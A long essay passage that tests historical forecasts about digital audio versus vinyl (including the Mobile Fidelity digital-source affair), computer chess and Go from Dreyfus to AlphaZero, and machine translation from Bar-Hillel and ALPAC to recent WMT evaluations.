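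Mark Waldrep, who had made high-resolution recordings himself, objected that the test discs were not truly high-resolution. Many came from old analogue tapes, such as Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*. If a disc holds nothing beyond the limits of a CD, the CD stage has nothing to remove. Real HD-Audio's *Meyer and Moran* includes both this complaint and Meyer's reply that enthusiasts had originally claimed to hear obvious improvements in the middle of the frequency range on discs like these. With matched levels and a blind test, he wrote, "all those obvious differences vanished in the clear morning air". I think both are right. The experiment is good evidence against the original claim, but it can't show whether people would hear the difference on recordings that use the extra resolution.

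In 2016 Joshua Reiss combined the results of 18 studies, which had about 450 participants and more than 12,000 trials in total. Listeners could tell high-resolution from standard sound slightly more often than they would by chance, and trained listeners were right about 60 per cent of the time, according to the Centre for Digital Music at Queen Mary University of London, where he worked. A listener who heard the difference in one trial in five and guessed in the rest would average 60 per cent. Reiss thought the studies that found no audible difference tended to be more flawed. Some critics replied that he had cherry-picked the studies.

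A small Japanese experiment suggests that the sampling rate can make an audible difference under ideal conditions. Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing* reports that seven young people in an echo-free room compared 48, 96 and 192 kHz versions of white noise and very short clicks, but not music. All but one of the direct comparisons gave a significant result.

Blind tests can also miss real faults. Swedish Radio tested a system for compressing digital sound in over 20,000 trials with 60 expert listeners, and none noticed a faint whistle. One engineer heard it almost at once because he knew what to listen for, according to Stereophile's *The AES Workshop on Data Compression* (1992). Training may have helped Reiss's listeners for the same reason.

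The claim that digital conversion makes music harsh or lifeless looks wrong. Some trained listeners can probably hear a small difference between CD quality and higher-resolution audio, but it is nothing like what Sax or Young described. None of these tests measured whether people enjoy an LP more than a CD of the same album. They may well, because the two are easy to tell apart and an LP adds distortion and noise that some people like. In that case the LP adds the warmth, and a digital copy of the LP should keep it.

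### Mobile Fidelity's secret

In 2022 many record collectors learned that they had been listening to records made from digital copies for years without knowing it, which amounted to a blind test. Mobile Fidelity Sound Lab, a California label, sells vinyl reissues of famous albums for up to $100 each. Buyers believed that it cut them directly from the original analogue tapes, and in 2020 its customer service assured one of them that "there is no analog to digital conversion in our vinyl cutting process". In fact the company had been cutting records from digital copies of the tapes, a practice that Audioholics' *Mobile Fidelity's Digital Vinyl Debacle* (2022) dates back to 2011.

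Mobile Fidelity raised suspicions when it announced 40,000 copies of Michael Jackson's *Thriller*, made by a process that needs a freshly cut disc for every thousand or so records. Cutting those discs directly from the original tape would have meant playing it at least 40 times, which Sony, the tape's owner, would hardly have allowed. In July 2022 Mike Esposito, a record-shop owner in Phoenix, reported on YouTube that the company was using digital files, and its engineers confirmed this to him a week later.

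Michael Fremer, a leading vinyl reviewer and champion of analogue sound, had praised several of these records. In 2013 he wrote of an album by The Band that "you'll have no doubt you're listening to a tape source". In 2016 he thought, halfway through one side of Santana's *Abraxas*, "This might be the best record I've ever heard." Mobile Fidelity later confirmed that it had used a digital step in making *Abraxas*.

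Fremer answered that he could hear digital sources 90 per cent of the time and had given the label many bad reviews, but he also said he had never suspected a digital source and had blamed tonal adjustments for what he disliked. Before the news came out, he had invited readers to compare two unlabelled versions of Carole King's *Tapestry*, and only 37 per cent of the 719 who replied preferred Mobile Fidelity's. That split is too uneven to be chance, so readers did hear a difference. But it is weak evidence about the digital step, because engineers had also prepared the two records differently. And Fremer had sent readers digital recordings of both, which evidently preserved the difference they heard.

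This accidental test avoided a common audiophile complaint about formal ones, that switchboxes and strangers' equipment make it hard to listen properly. These people listened at home, on their own systems, for as long as they wanted. The test's weakness is that they believed the records were all-analogue, and someone who has paid $100 for such a record may hear analogue sound because they expect to. They also had no otherwise identical record made without the digital step to compare. Nor does the affair show that CDs lack nothing audible, since the company's digital copies had a far higher resolution. Some were sampled 11.28 million times a second, according to *The MoFi Mess* (Valin, 2022).

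Buyers sued Mobile Fidelity, which had sold more than 634,000 copies of about 123 such titles, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023). The settlement let buyers return a record for a full refund, or keep it and receive either a 5 per cent refund or a coupon for 10 per cent of the price. Audioholics had expected the records to lose much of their resale value, but the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had a settlement to defend, reported that most if not all well-kept copies were selling for more than they had cost new.

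A reader of the court file reported in the forum thread *Do Mobile Fidelity Vinyl Re-issues Have a Digital Step in the Process?* that at least 40,000 people were eligible but only 1,002 filed claims. Those who didn't file may still have minded, since claimants had to find proof of purchase, and anyone who had already sold a record in disgust got nothing for it.

### What people bought

CDs were outselling LPs in the United States by 1988, and CD sales peaked at about 940 million discs in 2000, so Sax was wrong about adoption. A reader of Audio predicted more accurately in its letters column, *Signals & Noise* (1984), that the LP would "go the way of the 78s by the end of this decade". This was nearly true in 1990 but seems less accurate now.

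The CD lost its lead to formats with worse sound. A typical early MP3 file used about an eleventh as much data as a CD, and discarded parts of the music that most listeners would not notice. People copied and bought these files, then subscribed to streaming services, which for years also sent compressed sound. Most of them cared more about convenience and price than about a small loss of fidelity, though some may also have come to like the compressed sound. Several services now offer CD quality or better.

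The table gives US wholesale revenue from the *Year-End Recorded Music Revenue Report* (2026) and the *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026), both from the RIAA, the American record companies' trade association. The total includes some smaller categories, such as fees for using music in films.

| | 2025 | Share of total | First half of 2026 | Change from first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
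| Streaming | $9,474m | 82% | $4,891m | +4.7% |
| Vinyl | $1,043m | 9% | $544m | +17.7% |
| CD | $312m | 3% | $171m | +58.6% |
| Downloads | $273m | 2% | $121m | −12.7% |
| Total | $11,535m | 100% | $5,975m | +6.9% |

Vinyl sales have grown for 19 years in a row. In 2025 they passed $1 billion for the first time since 1983 (The Washington Times, 2026), although a dollar bought about three times as much then. Americans bought 46.8 million vinyl records that year and 29.5 million CDs. Digital sound is clearly dominant, so vinyl has survived as a niche, but that niche is much larger than film projection's.

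By the scoring used for the Hammond organ and for film, Sax was right that many early CDs had a quality gap, but the gap was temporary and did not prevent adoption. Young's broader objection scores lower, because the blind tests give little evidence that the gap he described ever existed.

### What vinyl buyers pay for

Record companies received about $22 for each vinyl record in 2025, twice as much as for a CD. Many buyers could presumably have streamed the same album at no extra cost. Some surely prefer the sound of an LP, and the blind tests give no reason to doubt them. But fidelity to the original recording is a poor explanation for most of the sales.

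Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl* was the best-selling vinyl album of 2025 in the United States, with more than 1.6 million copies sold, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026). Studios record and mix most new pop on computers, so an LP of it is usually a vinyl copy of a digital recording. In the late 2000s, vinyl buyers were mostly men of 55 to 70 with expensive stereos, the Montreal shop owner Pierre Markotanyos recalls in Stereophile's *Return to Analog's Pierre Markotanyos*, but that has changed. The head of the RIAA, Mitch Glazier, calls vinyl "both a listening experience and collectable art" in RAMP's *RIAA Releases '25 Year End Music Revenue Report*.

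CD sales fell in 2025 but recovered in 2026, growing three times as fast as vinyl sales. This also suggests that many people want an object to own, since buyers who mainly wanted to avoid digital sound would have little reason to choose CDs. However, the 2026 figures cover only half a year, and a few popular releases could account for much of the growth.

Many of Mobile Fidelity's customers had loved how its records sounded before they learned that a digital step was used to make them. The plaintiffs said they would have paid less, or bought nothing, had they known. This is a preference about how a record is made, and Fremer defended it openly. He said it's "really not so" that "it only matters how it sounds," and he thought everybody who buys these records is entitled to know what they are buying.

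## Did chess require an intuition that computers lacked?

Critics of computer chess said that a chess master relies on intuition and that a computer has none. This claim about how a player thinks is easier to test than claims about what an audience perceives in digital film and sound, because games have results. Most of the critics' forecasts were about parity, here meaning a program that could beat the best human players, and did not address whether people would give up chess.

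People who did not play chess also cared whether computers could match the best players. According to Fortune (2018), Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985, recalled that people had seen chess as a way to understand the human mind, and expected that a computer able to beat the strongest player would mark "the dawn of artificial intelligence".

### Zeroing in and counting out

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to study the prospects for thinking machines. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early successes had kept them working for centuries on something their methods could not do. Chess was one of his main examples.

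An average chess position allows about 30 legal moves, and each of them allows about 30 replies. A program looking ahead two moves by each side would face about 810,000 sequences, so it seemed to need a way to ignore most of them. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, thought masters did this with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that researchers could discover these rules by having masters think aloud.

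Dreyfus doubted that masters had such rules. He pointed to a transcript in which a player first notices that an enemy rook has no defender, and only then works through particular moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He argued that the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, because people consider fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move. He thought that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, made one area look promising or dangerous.

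Simon could reply that the player had been counting unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player would ever switch to counting slowly and consciously. If the unconscious counting was good, it could have continued until it found the best move, and if it was bad, he saw no advantage in doing the same thing consciously. But a fast, rough method might pick out a few moves for a slow, accurate one to check. Papert, a critic of Dreyfus, pointed out that chess programs already worked roughly this way.

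Zeroing in has held up well as a description of how people play chess. Dr. Dobb's reports that grandmasters who saw a position for a few seconds could reconstruct it better than weaker players could, but that everybody did badly when the pieces stood on random squares. Grandmasters also searched more narrowly than weaker players and had trouble explaining their "intuitively" good moves.

Dreyfus also argued that a program could not fully evaluate a chess position without circular reasoning. It would need to know which pieces are in danger. That depends on what defends them, who is ahead and whether a capture would allow a forced checkmate, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A crude definition of danger would avoid this problem but make the program play crudely, so Dreyfus thought the program's limits would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of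 practice".

### What did Dreyfus predict?

Dreyfus became notorious for a prediction that journalists wrongly attributed to him, that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, trace this story to a sentence about one past game, which Newell and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In 1997, the day after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said on live television that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess.

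Martin and Williams largely support him. The 1965 report did say that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and chess meets that condition. But Dreyfus also forecast what computers would do in practice. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and put chess in the fourth, which he thought digital computers could handle only to a small extent. He said significant developments there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing model. He added that "the boundary is near". Deep Blue was a digital computer, so these forecasts were wrong.

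Dreyfus's claims were also vague, as Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) noticed. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter printed the game with a line from Dreyfus's report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) argued that if Mac Hack counted as a significant development, Dreyfus's method had already misled him. If only a world champion would count, Papert added, Dreyfus had given no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary human ability.

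The game against Dreyfus was a poor test of Mac Hack. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, published by a chess coach, describes Dreyfus as "simply a beginner". But Mac Hack also won a few tournament games, and a few years later Dreyfus rated the best computer as a class C amateur, which means 1400 to 1599 points on the American scale, compared with at least 2200 for a master.

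Two of Papert's points have lasted better than the joke about the game. One was that engineers cannot use people's impressions of how they think to determine how a machine must work to get the same result. The other was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

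Dreyfus returned to the question in 1979, in an introduction reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992). By then a program called Chess 4.5 had won all five of its games in the class B section of an American tournament and had won a Minnesota tournament against stronger players. Dreyfus called these results unexpected. He still doubted that computers could look much further ahead without better heuristics, and he expected that wherever expertise comes from experience, some experts would keep outperforming the best programs. That forecast held for chess for about two decades before it failed.

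### Five other forecasts

Simon made the opposite mistake. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Ten years later the best program was beating beginners, and a computer did not defeat the world champion in a match until 1997.

David Levy, a Scottish international master, made the best forecast when he bet several computer scientists in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. His final challenger was Chess 4.7, from a family of programs that won eight of the first ten North American computer championships, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. Levy beat it in 1978 by 3½ points to 1½. He did worse when he forecast without the bet's deadline and measure of success. While the bet was still running, he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science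 fiction.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had similar views about translation, guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program devoted solely to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalls finding this far-fetched even at the time. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved it wrong.

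In an interview around 1989, after computers had beaten two leading grandmasters, Kasparov called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous" and said that no machine would ever beat him. In February 1996 he lost a game to Deep Blue but won the match. Most commentators were relieved, according to Science Musings' *Deep Blue vs human self-esteem* (1996). Kasparov wrote that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table, but thought he had a few years left. Deep Blue beat him in a rematch a little over a year later.

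People who worked on computer chess made better predictions as a group. In a poll well before the match, individual guesses ran from ten years to never, but the most common view was that a program would be champion by 2000 or shortly after. They probably did better because they watched programs improve from one tournament to the next, while Dreyfus and Hofstadter reasoned from what chess seemed to require.

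### How the programs improved

A traditional chess program looks ahead through moves and replies to a certain depth. It then scores the position at the end of each sequence with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the value of the pieces and of features such as control of the centre. The program works backwards from these scores to its best move, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself.

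Searching ahead largely avoids the circle that Dreyfus described, because the program does not need a full definition of danger. If a rook is in danger, the search reaches positions in which the opponent has captured it, and a simple count of the pieces shows the loss. A deeper search therefore reduces the amount of chess knowledge that must be built into the program's formula.

Exponential growth was also less of an obstacle than it looked. Suppose a program has found a good move and is examining a second one. If it finds a reply that makes the second move worse than the first, it can drop the second move without examining any other replies. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, does not change which move the program chooses. A search of 12 half-moves (six moves by each side) with 30 choices at each step covers 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, positions. If the program always tries the best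 move first, alpha–beta cuts that to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take 84 years and the shortened one about seven seconds. Real programs do not order moves perfectly, but they come close enough to search this deeply.

Deep Blue ran at that speed in 1997 and took about three minutes per move, the Washington Examiner reports. It therefore examined about 36 billion positions per move, 12,000 times the 3 million that Dreyfus gave for Chess 4.5. With efficient pruning, a 12,000-fold increase adds five or six half-moves to the search. Dreyfus had estimated that computers and human masters both looked six or seven half-moves ahead, so faster hardware nearly doubled how far ahead the computer could look.

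Dreyfus had come close to seeing this. In a footnote to the 1965 report, he observed that wherever anyone had compared them, programs without heuristics did at least as well as programs with them. He was criticizing Simon's attempt to imitate human thought, and the criticism was sound. But his observation also suggested that programmers could succeed by giving up the imitation. The programs in the Chess series succeeded this way in the 1970s, by considering every legal move.

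The table shows how programs fared against people.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Newell, Shaw and Simon's | Ten-year-old novice | Lost |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | Dreyfus | Won |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 | Class B tournament players | Won 5–0 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Levy | Lost 1½–3½ |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Kasparov | Lost 0–2 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Levy | Won 4–0 |
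| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Lost 2–4 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Won 3½–2½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | Won 4–2 |

The 1997 match was the first that a reigning champion lost to a machine under standard tournament conditions, according to *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026). For some years afterwards, experts still disagreed about how strong the machines were. ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* records that Kramnik considered Fritz, a commercial program, clearly stronger than Deep Blue, and that Kasparov disagreed. Kasparov has since said that a free phone app is stronger than Deep Blue.

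The best programs now have ratings of about 3600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. On the usual scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, so a program at 3600 should score about 98 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak. This figure is rough because programs get their ratings by playing one another rather than people.

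### Did the machines acquire intuition?

Deep Blue mostly managed without intuition, but its play could look intuitive. In the second game of the 1997 match, it passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that left Kasparov with no active play. Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened. IBM denied it and later published the computer's logs. The best player in the world had taken a computer's calculation for human judgment, in something close to an accidental blind test, like Ebert's failure to notice that he was watching a digital projection.

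Humans did contribute to Deep Blue's play in the last game. Kasparov made a move that allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight, expecting that it would not, since computers did not give up a piece without calculating a concrete gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice at once, and it was sound. In ChessBase's *What is Garry up to*, Kasparov explains that the speed of the reply showed the move was already in the computer's stored openings, which grandmasters had helped to prepare.

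Deep Blue could also consult 700,000 recorded grandmaster games. Martin and Williams argue that these gave it access to expert know-how that nobody had to turn into rules, a possibility Dreyfus had overlooked. The games probably did help, mainly in the opening, but later programs showed that a computer could do without them.

AlphaZero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules. It used a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. For each position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. These outputs were worthless at first. The program played against itself, using the network to decide which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. This search usually found a better move than the network had first suggested, so the training process adjusted the network to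 better match the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The cycle then repeated.

After about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the leading conventional program. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. Critics complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

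In the first match, AlphaZero examined about 5 million positions for each move, while Stockfish examined about 4 billion. Five million is not many more than Chess 4.5 examined in the 1970s, when a good master could beat it. Most of AlphaZero's improvement over Chess 4.5 must therefore have come from choosing better positions to examine and judging them more accurately, which is much like zeroing in. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a network to choose moves without search. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, a level that few grandmasters reach. However, the network had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored, so its training relied on a great deal of counting out.

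Computers first played chess well without intuition and later acquired something that serves the same purpose. Dreyfus can claim some credit for the second step, since in 1992 he welcomed neural networks because they learn responses from examples without being given rules. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of teaching notes on Dreyfus's report, Wollowski (2024) describes a DeepMind program as judging positions by pattern recognition. But these networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought in 1965 were the wrong kind of machine.

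Hofstadter later made a different complaint, dismissing Deep Blue's very good chess with "so what?" because it tells us nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard, according to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. This is a reasonable objection from someone who wants to understand the mind, but it has no bearing on who wins.

An objection that a machine lacks some mechanism, such as intuition, predicts a result only if nothing else can do that mechanism's job. Dreyfus had good evidence that people zero in, but very little evidence that a player must do so to win. In *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998), a lecture given eight months after Deep Blue's victory, he still argued that experts who have to state their rules fall back to the level of beginners, and that programs built from those rules play like beginners too. That may well be true, and it helps to explain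 why the early programs stalled, but Deep Blue had won mainly by another method. Someone who hears that a machine lacks intuition should ask which games it will lose because of that, to whom, and until when, all of which Levy's bet specified.

### Go

Dreyfus had put the board game Go in the same class as chess. Go was harder for computers because a position allows around 250 moves and nobody had found a simple formula for judging who is ahead, so brute-force search achieved little. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. A Taiwanese foundation had offered more than a million dollars for a program that could beat a young professional by 2000, but no program won the prize.

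In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks trained first on human games and then through self-play. So Dreyfus was probably right that playing Go well requires something like zeroing in, at least in practice, but wrong that a digital computer could not do it.

The machine version of intuition has odd gaps. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding its stones while making diversionary moves elsewhere on the board. A decent human player would have seen the danger. Pelrine learned the tactic from another computer program, which had discovered the weakness.

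### Why people still play

Bolter (1984) wrote that a breakthrough in computer chess would put only a very small number of masters out of work. Even that seems to have been too pessimistic. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although many rarely play, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Some players did take defeat by computers hard. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player could no longer be at the top.

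Professional chess players now routinely prepare and analyse with computers. Dreyfus foresaw part of this in 1965, when he wrote that a player who could call on a machine to count out moves would be "a formidable opponent". From 1998 some tournaments allowed such partnerships, and in 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won one that included grandmasters. As programs improved, their human partners contributed less.

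By the scoring used for film and sound, the gap in chess was temporary, but adoption depends on the market. Computers dominate analysis but have replaced hardly any human competitors. Strong programs play one another online at a higher standard than any world championship, but far fewer people watch. Spectators seem to prefer games between people because they want to see what a person can do under pressure, including the mistakes.

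Organizers protect that preference by excluding computers from human tournaments and searching players for hidden devices. Simon allowed for such a ban in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition".

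## Did translation require an understanding that machines lacked?

Judging a translation is harder than judging a chess program, which either wins or loses. Two skilled translators will render the same page differently, and somebody has to judge between them. The best-known objection to machine translation avoids this difficulty because it concerns a single word that a translator gets either right or wrong.

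The objection came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher. Unlike Dreyfus, who criticized computer chess from outside the field, Bar-Hillel had begun working on machine translation in 1951 and organized a conference on it at MIT the next year. By 1960 he thought many of his colleagues were pursuing a goal they could not reach.

### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of a boy named John who finally finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

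Grammar does not help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses and both kinds of pen can contain things. Readers rely on knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could settle an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for a reader who already knows about the world. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will choose the writing instrument both in "The pen was in the inkstand", where that is correct, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is wrong.

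Colleagues usually asked why they couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts a person knows is in a sense infinite, because people infer most of them when they need them. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored either fact. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

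I think the argument about knowledge was sound, but it proves less than Bar-Hillel wanted. He admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. So he had shown only that a machine without this knowledge would sometimes make mistakes. Human translators make mistakes too, and we can't tell which makes more without counting them.

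### The forecast of 1962

Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) turned the argument into a forecast in *The Future of Machine Translation*, published in the Times Literary Supplement. He wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific and technical texts, and that machines would therefore compete with people only "under very exceptional circumstances". He left out literary translation, which he said he was not qualified to discuss.

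He supported the claim about adoption with a rough calculation. A good translator might spend two hours on a page of Russian science and charge £2, and a machine would cost about the same. If a hundred scientists read the page, they would need six minutes each for the human translation, or ten hours in all, and at least twelve minutes each for the machine translation, or twenty hours. At £1 an hour, using the machine would waste £10 of the scientists' time to save two hours of the translator's.

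Bar-Hillel did see a future for machines that produced drafts for people to correct, a practice now called post-editing. He expected the results to be about as good as purely human work and occasionally better, though not yet economical. He was much less interested in machines that learn, and called speculation about using them for translation premature.

### The ALPAC report

The US government published its own review in November 1966. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded research on machine translation for about a decade, and in 1964 their joint group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review the results. In *ALPAC*, a historian's summary of the report, Hutchins (1996) points out that few of the many people who know the report by reputation know what it said.

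Much of it was about whether anybody needed machine translation. The committee looked only at the government's demand for translations from Russian, and found no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. Slow turnaround was a problem, but using a machine did not fix it. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division took at least 65 days to get a document back from outside contractors, and 109 days when it used its own machine, mostly because of the editing and production that followed.

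The psychologist John Carroll ran an experiment to rate the quality of human and machine translations of scientific text. Readers could decipher most of the raw machine output, but it was sometimes misleading or wrong, and it took about twice as long to read. Human translation cost the agencies between $9 and $66 per thousand words. Counting readers' time, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

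The report's evidence on post-editing was mixed. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. The report nevertheless quoted at length from a translator who had disliked post-editing.

The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending instead on ways to evaluate translations and produce them faster, and on glossaries and other aids for human translators. Pierce separately urged support for computational linguistics as a science.

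Large-scale US government funding stopped for about twenty years, and for a long time researchers were embarrassed to admit an interest in the subject. Hutchins thinks people exaggerate the effect somewhat. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s, and some others, including Georgetown University's, had lost their funding before the report appeared. He also thinks the $20 million the government was said to have wasted was nearer $12–13 million, because the total included conferences, unrelated linguistics and a good deal of computer equipment.

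Hutchins judges that ALPAC was right to be sceptical, since the translations were poor and did not justify the money. He also thinks it was right about the value of translators' aids and basic research. He faults it for ignoring business needs and languages other than Russian, and for unfairly comparing new systems working on unprepared text with a 1954 demonstration built to translate a small set of chosen sentences.

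The report's forecast has proved more accurate than Bar-Hillel's. "No immediate or predictable prospect" was true in 1966 and for many years afterwards, while Bar-Hillel's "never" did not allow for a new method. The report might have helped make its forecast come true by reducing funding, but I doubt that it delayed good translation by much, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anybody had in the 1970s.

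### How programs learned about pens

For about two decades after ALPAC, most translation programs followed rules that linguists wrote by hand. A linguist could add a rule that "pen" means an enclosure whenever a box is in it, but that rule would fail on another sentence, as Bar-Hillel had said. Rules worked best on texts where such ambiguities rarely arose. From 1977, a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary.

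Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried statistics instead. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate an English sentence *e*, their method looks for the French sentence *f* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*)

The first factor is how likely *f* is to occur in French, which the program estimates from French text. The second is how likely *e* is as a translation of *f*, which it estimates from the paired sentences. No one has to write a rule about pens, because the program counts how people have translated the word before. But members of parliament presumably mention writing pens more often than playpens, and these programs used only a few neighbouring words at a time. They therefore tended to choose the most common meaning, so Bar-Hillel's objection still applied to them.

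Neural networks, which Google Translate began using in late 2016, can take the whole sentence into account. The network represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers. In the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, each layer recalculates a word's list by mixing in numbers from the other words, giving more weight to those that matter most for its meaning. "Pen" therefore gets different numbers near "toy box" than near "ink". The network also uses word order, so it can distinguish Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences. As with AlphaZero, training adjusts the network's numbers, here to bring its output closer to human translations.

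Large language models learn from a much wider range of text, most of which is not translation. In training, a model predicts the next word of books, web pages and conversations, including many about toddlers and their toys. Nobody gives it a list of the sizes of things, but people who write about playpens mention what is inside them, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn something that works like knowledge of sizes.

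Bar-Hillel was right that nobody could write the encyclopedia and that, contrary to Weaver's view, the surrounding text is not enough by itself. But he wrongly assumed that a person would have to supply the knowledge. Programs got it from other people's writing, through the kind of machine learning he had set aside as premature.

Current models should translate the sentence about John's toy box correctly, but it is no longer a fair test, because textbooks have discussed it for decades and the models were trained on them. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". A reader knows that holders of a men's record are men, so a translator needs another word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated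 "nurses" as *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*.

### Hofstadter's complaint and the first claims of parity

Douglas Hofstadter, who had guessed wrongly about chess, published an essay called "The Shallowness of Google Translate" in The Atlantic in January 2018. He had the program translate into French a short passage about a couple who have two of everything, his car and her car, his towels and hers. French possessives take their gender from the thing owned, not the owner, so Google Translate produced the equivalent of "there is his car and his car", which lost the distinction between his and hers. Hofstadter rewrote the French to make clear whose car was whose. He argued that the program processed text without any idea what it was about.

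This was a fair description of Google Translate in 2018. Hofstadter was also more careful than he had been about chess, accepting that a machine could in principle translate admirably. But he thought it would first need ideas, emotions and experiences like a person's, and that this was still extremely far off. Within about five years, language models were handling passages like the ones he had used. In a 2023 interview, he said their progress had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

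Two months after the essay, Microsoft researchers announced that they had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters scored sentences one at a time and did not, on average, prefer the human versions. Two groups soon found problems with the test. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed whole articles instead of single sentences to professional translators, who preferred the human translations. Toral and colleagues noticed that about half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, which makes them easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, the human translations ranked higher.

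The fault resembled that of the Hammond test, where most excerpts lasted fifteen seconds or less. A program that translates each sentence separately can call the same person "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time will not notice the change.

### The evaluations of 2024 and 2025

The main public comparison, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), now meets both criticisms. WMT collects new texts originally written in the source language and has professionals translate them. Annotators then mark the errors in whole passages and score each passage from 0 to 100, judging the human translation in the same way as the machine translations. WMT uses a statistical test to group together results that are too close to separate reliably.

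Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. One of the four exceptions was Hindi, where the organizers knew the human translation was poor. The best machine translations from English into Spanish were nearly flawless.

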